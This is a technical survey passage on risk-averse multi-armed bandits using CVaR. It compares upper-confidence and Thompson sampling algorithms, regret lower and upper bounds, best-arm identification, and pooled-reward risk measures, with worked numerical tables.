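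The improvement disappears on the arms from the lower bound. If an arm pays 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, every quantile above level α is 1. Shifting the distribution by c removes a fraction c/α of the zeros and raises the upper confidence limit by c/α, as in U-UCB. The learner keeps returning to this arm until c/α falls below Δ. At α = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, that takes about a million pulls, times a logarithmic factor, although about 10,000 samples are enough to begin distinguishing the arms. The 1/α in the worst-case bound therefore comes from the algorithm itself, not only from its proof.

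### Adding a bonus of the right size

Brown-UCB, also from Tamkin and co-authors, goes back to the plug-in estimate and adds a bonus that depends on α in the right way. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the upper limit is

estimate + √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αN)).

The bonuses for A arms sharing K pulls sum to order √(AK/α), so the regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. However, the proof uses Brown's inequality, which assumes continuous rewards. Wang and colleagues note that this assumption excludes the all-or-nothing arms used in the lower bound, and conclude that Brown-UCB's upper confidence bound can fail to be optimistic when rewards are discontinuous.

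They are right that the proof has this problem, but for rewards in [0, 1] the algorithm does not. Brown's inequality with the better rate limits how far the estimate can exceed the true CVaR, but optimism requires a limit on how far it can fall below. Bernstein's inequality at the quantile gives that limit without assuming continuity. With ℓ = ln(1/δ), the true CVaR is at most √(2ℓ/(αN)) + ℓ/(αN) above the estimate. If αN is less than 5ℓ, Brown-UCB's bonus is more than 1, so the estimate plus the bonus exceeds the true CVaR, which is at most 1. If αN is at least 5ℓ, the two Bernstein terms add up to at most 1.87√(ℓ/(αN)), while the bonus is at least 2.23√(ℓ/(αN)). Brown-UCB is therefore optimistic for discontinuous rewards too, at the same confidence level.

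Bernstein-UCB uses the Bernstein terms directly. In each round, the learner does the following for every arm:

1. For each threshold b in [0, 1], it computes the average shortfall of the arm's N past rewards below b.
2. It subtracts the bonus √(2αL/N) + L/N, where L = ln(AK/δ), to obtain a low estimate of the expected shortfall.
3. It puts this low estimate into the threshold formula, dividing by α and subtracting from b, and maximises the result over b.

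It then pulls the arm with the largest maximum.

The bonus is the same for every b, so it does not affect which b is best. The maximum is at the empirical quantile, and the upper limit is the plug-in estimate plus √(2L/(αN)) + L/(αN). This is the earlier Bernstein limit with L in place of ln(1/δ), so it is valid even if the empirical quantile is far from the true one. Wang and colleagues suggest searching for b numerically and allow for a small error, but sorting the rewards gives the exact answer.

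The logarithm L is larger than for a single estimate because the limits must hold for all A arms after any number of pulls up to K. The number of pulls also depends on earlier rewards, so an inequality for a fixed number of independent samples can't be applied directly. The proof therefore treats each arm's K possible rewards as a sequence drawn before the first round, with the learner's choices determining only how much of each sequence it observes. The inequality is then applied to every initial segment of every sequence, AK segments in all.

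When the limits hold, the usual argument for optimism bounds the regret in a round by the chosen arm's bonus divided by α, plus the amount by which the estimate for that arm exceeds its true CVaR. Wang and colleagues bound this excess with their two-sided inequality. Both parts shrink like 1/√(αN), and they add up to

Regret(K) ≤ 4L√(AK/α) + 16AL²/α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The second term grows only logarithmically with K. The first agrees with the lower bound in A, K and α, so the remaining difference is in L and the constants. The marked-sample bound on the excess likewise holds for any bounded rewards, so the same calculation gives Brown-UCB the rate √(AK/α) without continuity.

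### Why the worse rate can win

An algorithm with the best rate in α does not necessarily add the smallest margin to a given arm's estimate. The table compares the four algorithms' margins for α = 0.05, A = 10, K = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and an arm with 10,000 pulls. The margins for CVaR-UCB assume a typical sample.

| Algorithm | Rewards uniform on [0, 1] | Reward 0 with probability 0.05, otherwise 1 |
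|---|---|---|
| U-UCB | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CVaR-UCB | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Brown-UCB | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bernstein-UCB | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On the uniform arm, CVaR-UCB's bonus is about an eighth of Bernstein-UCB's. The worst outcomes of that arm differ little from those just above them, so shifting the distribution changes the tail average very little. Bernstein-UCB's bonus is sized for a tail whose shortfall has variance α, the maximum possible, regardless of the data. On the all-or-nothing arm, the variance is close to α, and CVaR-UCB's bonus is larger than Bernstein-UCB's.

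Wang and colleagues therefore expect that CVaR-UCB may do better in practice unless α approaches 0. A learner could also compute both upper limits and use the smaller one, which is valid whenever both are. The only drawback is a slightly larger logarithm, because the failure probability has to cover both limits.

Experiments have mostly compared CVaR-UCB with U-UCB. Liang and Luo report that Tamkin and co-authors found an order-of-magnitude improvement, which their own bound did not explain. Baudry and colleagues tested both algorithms in a crop simulator, where each arm was one of four planting dates for rain-fed maize and the reward was the yield. They set the maximum yield to 10 tonnes per hectare and ran the 10,000-round experiment 1,040 times. The table gives the average regret in tonnes per hectare. The random-choice column follows from the CVaRs they list for the four dates.

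| Tail fraction α | Random choice | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 3,128 | 760 |
| 0.20 | 6,030 | 4,867 | 1,024 |
| 0.80 | 3,700 | 1,411 | 888 |

At α = 0.05, U-UCB did barely better than choosing dates at random. If each date has had 2,500 pulls, c is about 0.06, and the margin c/α, scaled to the range of yields, is 12 tonnes per hectare, while the CVaRs of the best and worst dates differ by only 0.54 tonnes. CVaR-UCB leaves out the worst 6% of harvests and averages the next 5%, so its margin depends on yields in bad years, which are far below 10 tonnes.

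CVaR-UCB's advantage over U-UCB shrank as α rose in Baudry and colleagues' synthetic problems. They averaged regret over 1,000 random problems, each with five arms, rewards in multiples of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. At α = 0.1, U-UCB's regret was a little over 600 and CVaR-UCB's was about 220. The regrets were 369 and 188 at α = 0.5, and 189 and 186 at α = 0.9. As α approaches 1, the quantile q moves towards the top of the range, so U-UCB's assumption that q = 1 adds little regret.

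CVaR-UCB also lost most of its advantage when the tail was small for the number of pulls per arm. With 30 arms and α = 0.05, its regret after 10,000 rounds was 2,016, against 2,150 for U-UCB. If the pulls are spread evenly, each arm has had about 330 pulls, and c is about 0.17. CVaR-UCB then compares the arms by their outcomes between the 17th and 22nd percentiles, none of which are in the worst 5%. After 40,000 rounds the gap had begun to widen, with a regret of 6,894 for CVaR-UCB and 8,493 for U-UCB. In a test at α = 0.01, neither algorithm's regret had begun to level off by the end.

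The two algorithms have the same worst-case bound, so these results cannot show how CVaR-UCB would compare with Bernstein-UCB, which appeared two years later. In all these experiments, a Thompson sampling method designed for low regret on a fixed problem did much better than either of the two algorithms.

### The bounds in numbers

The table evaluates the bounds for 10 arms with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, over one million and 100 million rounds. Regret cannot exceed K because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

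| Bound on the worst-case regret | K = 1,000,000 | K = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | 206 | 2,060 |
| Bernstein-UCB, published upper bound | 2,250,000 | 15,200,000 |
| Bernstein-UCB, with sharper steps in the proof | 460,000 | 4,150,000 |
| CVaR-UCB, upper bound | 950,000 | 11,000,000 |

At a million rounds, the published bound for Bernstein-UCB is more than twice the largest possible regret. It drops below K only after about 3.5 million rounds. Even at a hundred million rounds, it exceeds the bound for CVaR-UCB, despite its better dependence on α. This is because it contains the full logarithm L, which is about 24 here, while the CVaR-UCB bound contains only the square root of a logarithm.

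Much of this excess comes from the proof. The final summation in Wang and colleagues' proof turns √L into L, and summing the terms 1/√N directly avoids this. Replacing their two-sided inequality with the marked-sample bound removes most of the rest. The third row of the table shows the bound after both changes, for an algorithm that differs from theirs only in having slightly larger logarithms. This bound is lower than CVaR-UCB's in both columns, but at a million rounds it still allows an average regret of 0.46 per round.

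The lower bound is also loose. At a million rounds, its construction uses arms that fail 5% and 4.98% of the time, a CVaR gap of 0.0047, so a learner that never found the best arm would lose only about 4,700. The bound of 2ε²/α on the divergence is about four times too large when ε is small compared with α. Correcting it roughly doubles the lower bound to about 400, but the sharpest upper bound in the table is still more than a thousand times larger.

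Suppose the learner wants an average regret of at most 0.05. The sharper upper bound guarantees that Bernstein-UCB achieves this after about 70 million rounds. The lower bound does not determine how many rounds are necessary, because it never exceeds 0.02 per round in the range where it holds, even with the corrected divergence doubled only once K is large. With Δ = 0.05, the sample count 1/(αΔ²) is 8,000 pulls per arm, or 80,000 rounds in all, before logarithms and constants, which suggests that fewer than 70 million rounds may be enough.

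## Regret on a fixed bandit problem and finding the best arm

On a fixed set of arms, the CVaR regret of a good algorithm grows like ln K, which is slower than the worst-case rate of √(AK/α). The constant in front of ln K depends on each arm's whole reward distribution, so at α = 0.05, one inferior arm can require about 500 times as many pulls as another with the same CVaR.

### How many pulls an inferior arm needs

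A learner can stop trying an arm once the data rule out that it is the best. How long this takes depends on how closely a distribution with a high enough CVaR can imitate the arm's true distribution ν. The relevant quantity is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν, ν′) from ν to such a distribution:

K_inf(ν, c) = inf { KL(ν, ν′) : ν′ in the class, CVaR(ν′) ≥ c }.

The class contains every distribution that the learner considers possible, for example all distributions on [0, 1]. (The K in the name has nothing to do with the number of rounds.) Let c⋆ be the highest CVaR of any arm and Nᵢ(K) the number of times the learner pulls arm i in K rounds. Baudry and colleagues prove that, for every inferior arm i, as K grows,

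E[Nᵢ(K)] is at least about ln K / K_inf(νᵢ, c⋆).

Multiplying by the arm's gap and summing over arms gives a lower bound on regret. The bound applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of K on every problem in the class. Without this condition, the bound would fail for an algorithm that always pulls arm 3, which has no regret when arm 3 is best.

As in the proof of the worst-case lower bound, change arm i alone, replacing νᵢ by some ν′ with CVaR above c⋆, so that arm i becomes the best. A good algorithm gives arm i a vanishing share u of the rounds in the original problem and a share v close to 1 in the changed one. Only arm i's rewards differ between the two problems, so

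E[Nᵢ(K)] · KL(νᵢ, ν′) ≥ kl(u, v),

where kl(u, v) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities u and v. Because u is close to 0, kl(u, v) is about ln(1/(1 − v)). In the changed problem the algorithm pulls the other arms K(1 − v) times on average, and this number grows more slowly than any power of K. So 1 − v is roughly 1/K, and the right-hand side is about ln K. Choosing ν′ as close to νᵢ as possible gives the bound.

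### The cost of a small tail fraction

K_inf is easy to compute for an arm that pays 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, the arm's CVaR is 1 − p/α. The closest distribution on [0, 1] with CVaR c also pays only 0 or 1, because moving probability from intermediate rewards to 1 reduces the divergence without lowering the CVaR. This distribution pays 0 with probability α(1 − c), so K_inf = kl(p, α(1 − c)).

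In the two-arm example, the risky arm fails 3% of the time. At α = 0.05, it would match the safe arm's CVaR of 0.6 if it failed only 2% of the time. The table compares this with an arm that has the same CVaR at α = 0.005, and with two other arms that share a CVaR of 0.025.

| Inferior arm | α | Its CVaR and the best CVaR | K_inf | Pulls per unit of ln K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 0 with probability 3%, otherwise 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.0022 | 450 |
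| Pays 0 with probability 0.3%, otherwise 1 | 0.005 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.00022 | 4,600 |
| Pays 0 with probability 4.875%, otherwise 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 and 0.125 | 0.00029 | 3,500 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.05 | 0.025 and 0.125 | 0.15 | 7 |

If the CVaRs stay fixed, making the tail fraction ten times smaller makes K_inf about ten times smaller. The last two rows show how much the shape of the distribution matters. To reach a CVaR of 0.125, the all-or-nothing arm only has to fail 4.4% of the time instead of 4.9%. To reach the same CVaR, the uniform arm would need rewards below about 0.18 to make up 5% of outcomes instead of 18%, and a few dozen samples are enough to rule that out.

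All-or-nothing arms are close to the worst case, because K_inf is at least αΔ²/2 for any rewards in [0, 1], where Δ is the arm's gap. Suppose ν′ has CVaR at least c⋆, and let b be its α-quantile. By the threshold formula, the expected value of the shortfall (b − X)⁺ equals α(b − CVaR(ν′)) under ν′ and is at least α(b − CVaR(ν)) under ν, so the two expectations differ by at least αΔ. Consider a coin that lands heads with probability (b − X)⁺. Its outcome depends on the arm only through the reward X, so KL(ν, ν′) is at least the divergence between the coin's distributions under ν and ν′. That divergence is smallest when the expected shortfall under ν equals its minimum, α(b − CVaR(ν)), which is at most α. The inequality kl(x, y) ≥ (x − y)²/(2x), valid for x > y, then gives the bound αΔ²/2.

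An algorithm that attains the lower bound therefore has regret of at most about 2 ln K/(αΔ) for each inferior arm. The older guarantees for the upper-confidence algorithms U-UCB and CVaR-UCB are of order A ln K/(α²Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. Baudry and colleagues obtain the same order by bounding K_inf with Pinsker's inequality, and note that the older algorithms could be called order-optimal if that bound were tight for some arms. The coin argument shows that the Pinsker bound is not tight for any arm, and that the older guarantees are too large by a factor of order 1/α. For the arm that fails 3% of the time, U-UCB's guarantee allows 40,000 pulls per unit of ln K, compared with 450 in the table.

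### Thompson sampling for CVaR

The algorithms that attain the lower bound use Thompson sampling instead of upper confidence limits. The learner randomly draws a plausible reward distribution for each arm and pulls the arm whose draw looks best. Draws for an arm with few pulls vary a lot, so the learner still pulls it sometimes. Baudry and colleagues give two versions of Thompson sampling for CVaR.

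M-CVTS is for arms with a known, finite list of possible rewards. For each arm, the learner counts how often each reward has occurred, adds one to every count, and draws a vector of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with the resulting counts as parameters. This distribution is the Bayesian posterior for a learner who initially considers all probability vectors equally likely. The arm's score is the CVaR of the reward distribution given by the drawn probabilities. After 20 tries of the risky option without a failure, the plug-in estimate of its CVaR is 1, but about 65% of M-CVTS draws put the failure probability above 2%, and in those rounds the learner picks the safe option.

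B-CVTS needs only an upper bound on each arm's rewards. The learner adds this upper bound to the arm's record as if it were a reward, and in each round does the following for every arm:

1. It draws random weights for the recorded rewards, uniformly among all nonnegative weights that sum to one.
2. It computes the CVaR of the reweighted rewards.

It then pulls the arm with the highest CVaR.

The added reward lets the learner return to an arm whose first rewards were low. Suppose rewards lie in [0, 1], α = 0.05, and an arm's only reward so far is 0. Its score exceeds 0.6 when the weight on the 0 is below 0.02, which happens in 2% of rounds. So if 0.6 is the score to beat, the learner tries the arm again after about 50 rounds on average. If the next reward is also 0, the chance of a score above 0.6 drops to 0.04% per round, and the average wait rises to 2,500 rounds.

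For both algorithms, Baudry and colleagues prove that

Regret(K) ≤ Σᵢ Δᵢ ln K / K_inf(νᵢ, c⋆) + o(ln K),

where the sum is over the inferior arms. The leading term equals the lower bound. For M-CVTS the class in K_inf consists of the distributions on the known list of rewards, and for B-CVTS it consists of the continuous distributions below the known upper bound. The o(ln K) term has no explicit size, so the theorem does not say how many rounds it takes before the leading term dominates.

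The regret matches the lower bound because of how fast repeated pulls reduce the probability that a random draw makes an inferior arm look as good as the best one. After n pulls, this probability is about exp(−n K_inf), up to a factor that grows more slowly. Once n exceeds ln K/K_inf, it is at most about 1/K per round, so further pulls of the arm add only a bounded amount to the regret. The proof must also show that a few bad rewards cannot keep the learner away from the best arm for long. For B-CVTS, this step uses continuity, which makes it unlikely that the rewards recorded so far are nearly identical. If they were, reweighting them would hardly change the score.

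In the crop simulation, B-CVTS had much lower regret than CVaR-UCB, the better of the two upper-confidence algorithms. The table gives regret in tonnes per hectare.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 760 | 192 |
| 0.20 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 0.80 | 888 | 287 |

At α = 0.05, the best date has a CVaR of 538 kg per hectare and the next best has 287 kg, so a regret of 192 tonnes is equivalent to choosing the second-best date about 765 times. The latest of the four dates has the highest CVaR at all three tail fractions, but the date before it has a higher mean yield, 3,629 kg against 3,586 kg. The yield distributions have several peaks, including one near zero for years of bad harvest, so a standard parametric family would fit them poorly. B-CVTS needs the maximum yield as an input, but Baudry and colleagues found that setting it too high had little effect.

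In a test with 30 synthetic arms and α = 0.05, the regret of B-CVTS grew logarithmically. It rose by about 26 each time the number of rounds doubled, from 211 after 10,000 rounds to 237 after 20,000 and 264 after 40,000. The regret of CVaR-UCB almost doubled each time. On random problems with five arms and eleven possible rewards, M-CVTS had a regret of 39 at α = 0.1, 49 at α = 0.5 and 43 at α = 0.9, so the smaller tail fraction did not make these problems harder for it.

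### Other risk measures and unbounded rewards

B-CVTS can optimise other risk measures if the learner scores the reweighted rewards differently, for example by their Sharpe ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation). Chang and Tan proposed this general algorithm in 2022 but could not prove that it attains the lower bound. Chang (2026) proves this in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* for every continuous risk measure, when rewards lie in [0, 1] and have a bounded density. A risk measure is continuous if it changes little when the distribution function changes little.

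The obstacle was that the algorithm draws one random weight per recorded reward, so the dimension of the Dirichlet distribution grows with the number of pulls n. The general tail bound for Dirichlet draws then multiplies exp(−n K_inf) by a factor of order n^(n/2), which grows faster than the exponential shrinks. Chang reduces this factor by dividing [0, 1] into a fixed number M of equal bins and moving each reward to the end of its bin. This shifts every reward by at most 1/M, so the score of a continuous risk measure hardly changes. The total weights of the bins also follow a Dirichlet distribution, but with at most M components. The extra factor becomes n^((M−1)/2), which grows more slowly than the exponential shrinks. The bins are used only in the proof, so the algorithm is unchanged.

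This adds little for CVaR, since the theorem for B-CVTS already covers continuous bounded rewards. The proof also excludes distributions with atoms (single values with positive probability). With a bounded density, the probability in each bin shrinks as M grows, but an atom keeps all its probability in one bin however fine the grid is. The proof therefore doesn't cover the all-or-nothing arms, for which CVaR is hardest to learn. M-CVTS does cover them if the learner knows the possible rewards.

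Chang claims the same optimality for sub-Gaussian rewards, which include Gaussian ones. This part of the proof has a gap, and for CVaR the claim appears to be false. Unbounded rewards have no maximum to add to the record, so the modified algorithm pulls each arm once and then reweights only observed rewards. After a single pull, an arm's score is the reward it gave. Suppose the best arm's first reward is far below the CVaR of another arm. The learner returns to the best arm only if the other arm's score drops below that reward, and the probability of such a drop falls exponentially as the learner pulls the other arm. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the learner has a positive chance of never trying the best arm again, which makes its expected regret grow in proportion to K. The proof assumes that the expected waiting time is finite because the other arm's score can always drop far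 enough, but it ignores how quickly such a drop becomes less likely. In the bounded version, the chance of a return depends on the best arm's own record, which doesn't change while the learner pulls other arms.

Related methods have the same weakness. *New Insights into Bootstrapping for Bandits* (2018) proves that an algorithm which scores arms by resampling their past rewards can have almost linear regret on arms with rewards of 0 or 1, and that enough forced exploration lowers the regret to order K^(2/3). *Beyond Expected Values* (2026), which applies Thompson sampling for CVaR to tree search, adds a bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/√n to the score of an option that the learner has tried n times by round t. The bonus keeps growing with t, so the learner eventually returns to every option, but it tries each inferior option on the order of √t times instead of ln t.

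### Finding the best arm at a given confidence

If only the final choice matters, the learner can ignore regret and divide its pulls so as to settle the comparison quickly. In the fixed-confidence version of the problem, the learner decides when to stop and must then name the arm with the best CVaR with probability at least 1 − δ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the expected number of samples is at least

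ln(1/(4δ)) / V,

where V is the evidence per sample that the best division of pulls guarantees. To compute it, let the learner spend a share wᵢ of its pulls on arm i, and let arm 1 be the best. The alternative that is hardest to rule out changes only arm 1 and one rival j, lowering the CVaR of arm 1 and raising that of the rival until both equal some level x. The evidence per sample against this alternative is

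w₁ · K_low(ν₁, x) + wⱼ · K_inf(νⱼ, x),

where K_low is the smallest divergence from ν₁ to a distribution with CVaR at most x. V is the minimum of this expression over x and j when the shares are chosen to make that minimum as large as possible. The formula for regret has no K_low term because a low-regret learner pulls the best arm in almost every round anyway.

For two arms that fail 2% and 3% of the time, with α = 0.05, V is about 0.00052 and the best split of samples between them is almost equal. At δ = 0.05, the bound is about 3,100 samples in total. If the failure probabilities and α are all ten times smaller, the bound is about 32,000.

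Agrawal and colleagues attain the bound with an algorithm of the Track-and-Stop type. The learner treats the observed distributions as if they were the true ones, computes the best shares for them, and steers its pulls towards these shares while still trying every arm occasionally. It stops after n samples if the total evidence against every alternative with a different best arm is at least

ln((A − 1)/δ) + 5 ln(n + 1) + 2,

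and names the arm with the best observed CVaR. The error probability is at most δ, and as δ goes to 0 the ratio of the expected number of samples to ln(1/δ) is at most 1/V, as in the lower bound.

At ordinary confidence levels, the other terms in the threshold can matter more than δ. For the arms that fail 2% and 3% of the time, the evidence reaches the threshold only after about 120,000 samples, even if the learner uses the fact that all rewards are 0 or 1. The term 5 ln(n + 1) is then about 59, while ln(1/δ) is 3. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, with three heavy-tailed arms and a tail fraction of 0.4, 1/V was only about 50. The average number of samples over 1,000 runs was close to the lower bound at moderate δ, especially after they adjusted the bound for the extra terms.

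The theorem allows heavy tails as long as the learner knows a bound B on a moment E|X|ᵖ with p above 1. A larger B admits alternatives with more extreme outcomes, which makes V smaller, and the number of samples in the experiments was sensitive to B. Finding the best shares takes longer as the number of samples grows, so recomputing them after every pull makes the total computation time quadratic. Recomputing them only at geometrically spaced times makes it close to linear and increases the number of samples by at most a constant factor.

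Finding the arm with the best CVaR needs no special method if all arms belong to the same one-parameter exponential family, such as Gaussian rewards with a common variance. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the mean and CVaR then both increase with the parameter, so the arm with the best mean also has the best CVaR. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) proves a lower bound and gives a matching algorithm for the entropic value-at-risk, a related tail measure, with arbitrary rewards in [0, 1].

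### Finding the best arm with a fixed budget

Sometimes the number of pulls K is fixed in advance, and the aim is to minimize the probability of choosing the wrong arm. Prashanth and colleagues adapt a standard method called successive rejects, which has A − 1 phases. In each phase, the learner pulls all remaining arms equally often and then drops the one with the worst estimated CVaR, so the close competitors get the most pulls.

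With light tails, or with a known moment bound, the error probability of such methods can fall exponentially in K. Kagrecha and colleagues study a learner that knows only that some moment of order above 1 is finite. They treat outcomes as losses, so the best arm has the lowest CVaR. They prove that if an algorithm eventually finds the best of two arms on every such problem, its error probability falls more slowly than exponentially whenever the best arm has a power-law tail. This is again because a tiny change far out in the tail can make that arm's CVaR arbitrarily bad. An algorithm that relies on a moment bound to achieve exponential decay must therefore fail on some problem that violates the bound, no matter how large K is.

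A learner without this knowledge can still come close to exponential decay by clipping losses. Kagrecha and colleagues clip all losses at n^q, where n is the number of pulls and q is between 0 and 1/2. The error probability then falls like exp(−γK^(1−2q)), where γ depends on the problem, whereas with the plug-in estimator it falls only like a power of K. A smaller q gives faster decay in the long run, but more pulls are needed before the clipping level is high enough for the guarantee to apply. The table evaluates this condition for two arms with α = 0.05, a gap of 0.5 and a second moment of at most 1.

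| Clipping exponent q | Error probability | Pulls per arm before the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | exp(−γK^0.8) | 10²⁵ |
| 0.30 | exp(−γK^0.4) | 220 million |
| 0.45 | exp(−γK^0.1) | 370,000 |

If the learner has rough values for the moment bound and the gap, Kagrecha and colleagues recommend setting the clipping level to the one those values imply plus a slowly growing term. They tested this on ten arms. Five had heavy-tailed losses and a CVaR of 3.00, and five had exponential losses, the best with a CVaR of 2.55. With p = 1.9, B = 0.057 and a gap of 0.45, their formula clips losses at about 13. With the slightly different values p = 2, B = 0.05 and a gap of 0.6, it clips at 6.7, and the algorithm did very poorly.

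Clipping at 6.7 lowers the CVaR of the heavy-tailed arms from 3.00 to about 2.60 but barely changes the best arm's CVaR, which removes nine-tenths of the gap between them. More data cannot restore the gap while the clipping level stays fixed. Adding K^0.3 to 6.7 raises the level to about 22 at K = 10,000, which leaves a gap of 0.32. In the experiment, this version did nearly as well as the one that clipped at 13.

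## Risk measured over the whole learning run

CVaR regret depends on which arms or policies the learner chooses, not on the rewards it receives. It is easily confused with the CVaR of all the rewards in a run, the CVaR of the regret, and CVaR over the learner's uncertainty about its environment. Two learners can rank differently under these measures, which also depend on α in different ways.

### The CVaR of all rewards in a run

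Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, compute the CVaR of all K rewards in a run, which is the average of the lowest αK rewards. The learner tries to maximize the expected value of this average. One of their motivating examples is a medical trial that tests several drugs in sequence and needs to control the fatality rate.

With this objective, the best arm to pull next can depend on the rewards so far. Suppose K = 2 and α = 0.5, so only the lower of the two rewards counts. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1, 0.4 or 0 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best plan is to pull the variable arm first, pull it again after a 1, and switch to the constant arm after a 0.4, because another pull of the variable arm could then only lower the score. This plan has an expected score of 0.626, compared with 0.618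 for pulling the variable arm twice and 0.5 for pulling the constant arm twice.

In a long run, switching between arms no longer helps. Cassel and colleagues show that, under any policy, the pooled sample comes to resemble a mixture of the arms' reward distributions, with each arm weighted by its share of the pulls. They also show that pulling a single arm throughout is optimal in the limit, because a mixture never has a higher CVaR than the best of its parts.

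This fact follows from the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold b, the expected shortfall of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected shortfalls of its parts. If part i has weight wᵢ and distribution Fᵢ, then

CVaR(Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ) = sup over b of Σᵢ wᵢ { b − Eᵢ[(b − X)⁺]/α } ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ CVaR(Fᵢ).

The inequality holds because the left side uses the same b for every part of the mixture, while the right side uses the best b for each part. CVaR is therefore a convex function of the distribution, and the weighted average on the right is at most the largest CVaR of any part.

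For example, let α = 0.5 and compare a policy that always yields 0.5 with one that yields 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. The table gives the value of the expression in braces at the two relevant thresholds.

| Threshold b | Always 0.5 | 0 with probability 0.25, otherwise 1 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both policies have a CVaR of 0.5, but their thresholds differ, so the mixture has a lower CVaR. The worst half of the mixture's outcomes consists of zeros (12.5% of all outcomes) and rewards of 0.5 (37.5%), which gives a CVaR of 0.375.

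This does not contradict the benefits of diversification. An investor who puts half a stake in each policy receives 0.25 or 0.75, with a CVaR of 0.5. Sub-additivity applies to sums like this one, whereas a mixture gives the full reward of one policy chosen at random.

A learner that alternates between these two policies forever has no CVaR regret, because both are optimal, but the CVaR of its pooled rewards is about 0.375 instead of 0.5. For the pooled objective, the learner must settle on one arm, even if another is equally good. Cassel and colleagues accordingly assume a unique best arm in their regret bound for U-UCB. The bound also weights each pull of another arm by the distance between that arm's reward distribution and the best arm's, rather than by the gap in CVaR. If the gap is tiny, the learner may divide its pulls between the two arms for a long time, which adds almost no CVaR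 regret but can substantially lower the pooled CVaR.

Even with a single arm, the expected pooled CVaR differs from the arm's own CVaR, because the plug-in estimate is too high on average. If an arm pays 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0, but the expected pooled CVaR after 10,000 rounds is about 0.017. The difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Cassel and colleagues divide regret by K and, for sub-Gaussian rewards, prove a rate of √(ln K/K) on a fixed problem. The rate improves to ln K/K if the distribution functions of the arms and their mixtures rise steeply enough at the α-quantile. Their single-arm simulations show slower convergence for distributions that violate this kind of condition.

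For some other risk measures, a mixture of arms scores higher than any single arm. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Gini deviation, which measures how much outcomes vary. For an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it equals p(1 − p). Two arms with p = 0.4 and p = 0.9 score 0.24 and 0.09, but pulling the first 80% of the time and the second 20% gives a 1 in half of all rounds and scores 0.25. Maximising variability can make sense for security patrols that need to be unpredictable. A standard bandit algorithm would settle on one arm, so its total regret would grow in proportion to K. The paper's algorithms instead estimate the best proportions and adjust the pulls to match them.

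*Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a longer version, relates the difference to the shape of a distortion function h. For nonnegative rewards, the measures it covers have the form ∫ h(P(X > x)) dx, and h(u) = u gives the mean. If h is convex, a single arm is always optimal, and if h is strictly concave, a mixture is optimal in at least one problem. The CVaR used here has h(u) = max(0, 1 − (1 − u)/α), which is convex.

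In their summary of regret bounds, Tatlı and colleagues use "CVaR" to mean the average of the best outcomes, which has a concave distortion function h. They list it among the measures for which a single arm is optimal, but the list covers only arms that pay 0 or 1. With other rewards, mixing arms can help. For example, one arm might always pay 0.5 while another pays 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, each arm averages 0.5 over its best half of outcomes, but an even mixture of the two averages 0.625.

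### The CVaR of the regret

In *CVaR-Regret Bounds for Multi-armed Bandits*, Tan and Weng (2023) keep the usual aim of finding the arm with the best mean, but apply CVaR to the total regret. This regret varies from run to run, and its CVaR is the average over the α share of runs with the most regret. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2012) had earlier described an "exploration risk", a regret that comes from the variability of the algorithm itself.

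Tan and Weng show that, with suitable parameters, standard algorithms such as UCB can have bounds on the CVaR of regret that match those on expected regret. A bound on expected regret does not by itself guarantee an equally small bound on CVaR. Suppose a learner has a regret of 0.5 in each of a million rounds in one run out of a thousand, and negligible regret in the other runs. The expected regret is only 500, but the CVaR at α = 0.001 is 500,000. In general, the CVaR of a nonnegative regret can be as large as its expected value divided by α.

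*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* gives bounds for problems with several steps. The environment comes from a prior distribution, and the CVaR covers both this draw and all the randomness during learning. The bounds are for the worst prior. With returns between 0 and 1, the leading term of the upper bound is of order L√(SAK), where L is a logarithm that contains ln(1/α). For α below 1/4, the lower bound is

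(1 − 1/H) · min { K/8, √(AK ln(1/(4α))/24) }.

The upper bound uses the algorithm UCBVI, whose regret exceeds a level B with probability at most δ in every environment, and therefore under every prior. B grows only logarithmically in 1/δ. Since regret is at most K, the runs that exceed B add at most Kδ/α to the CVaR. Setting δ = α/K makes this addition at most 1 and increases only the logarithmic factor in B.

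The lower bound uses an environment with three states. The first action of an episode leads to a good state, which pays a reward at every later step, or to a bad state, which pays nothing. One action reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + ε and all others with probability 1/2. If the special action is equally likely to be any of the A actions, the learner chooses other actions at least half the time with probability at least

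(1/4) exp(−6Kε²/A).

The regret in such a run is at least (1 − 1/H)εK/2. The proof takes the largest ε for which the probability of such a run is at least α, so that these runs fill the worst α share. This gives ε² = A ln(1/(4α))/(6K), as long as ε stays below its cap of 1/4. Substituting this ε into the regret gives the bound. As α shrinks, ε grows only on the order of √ln(1/α).

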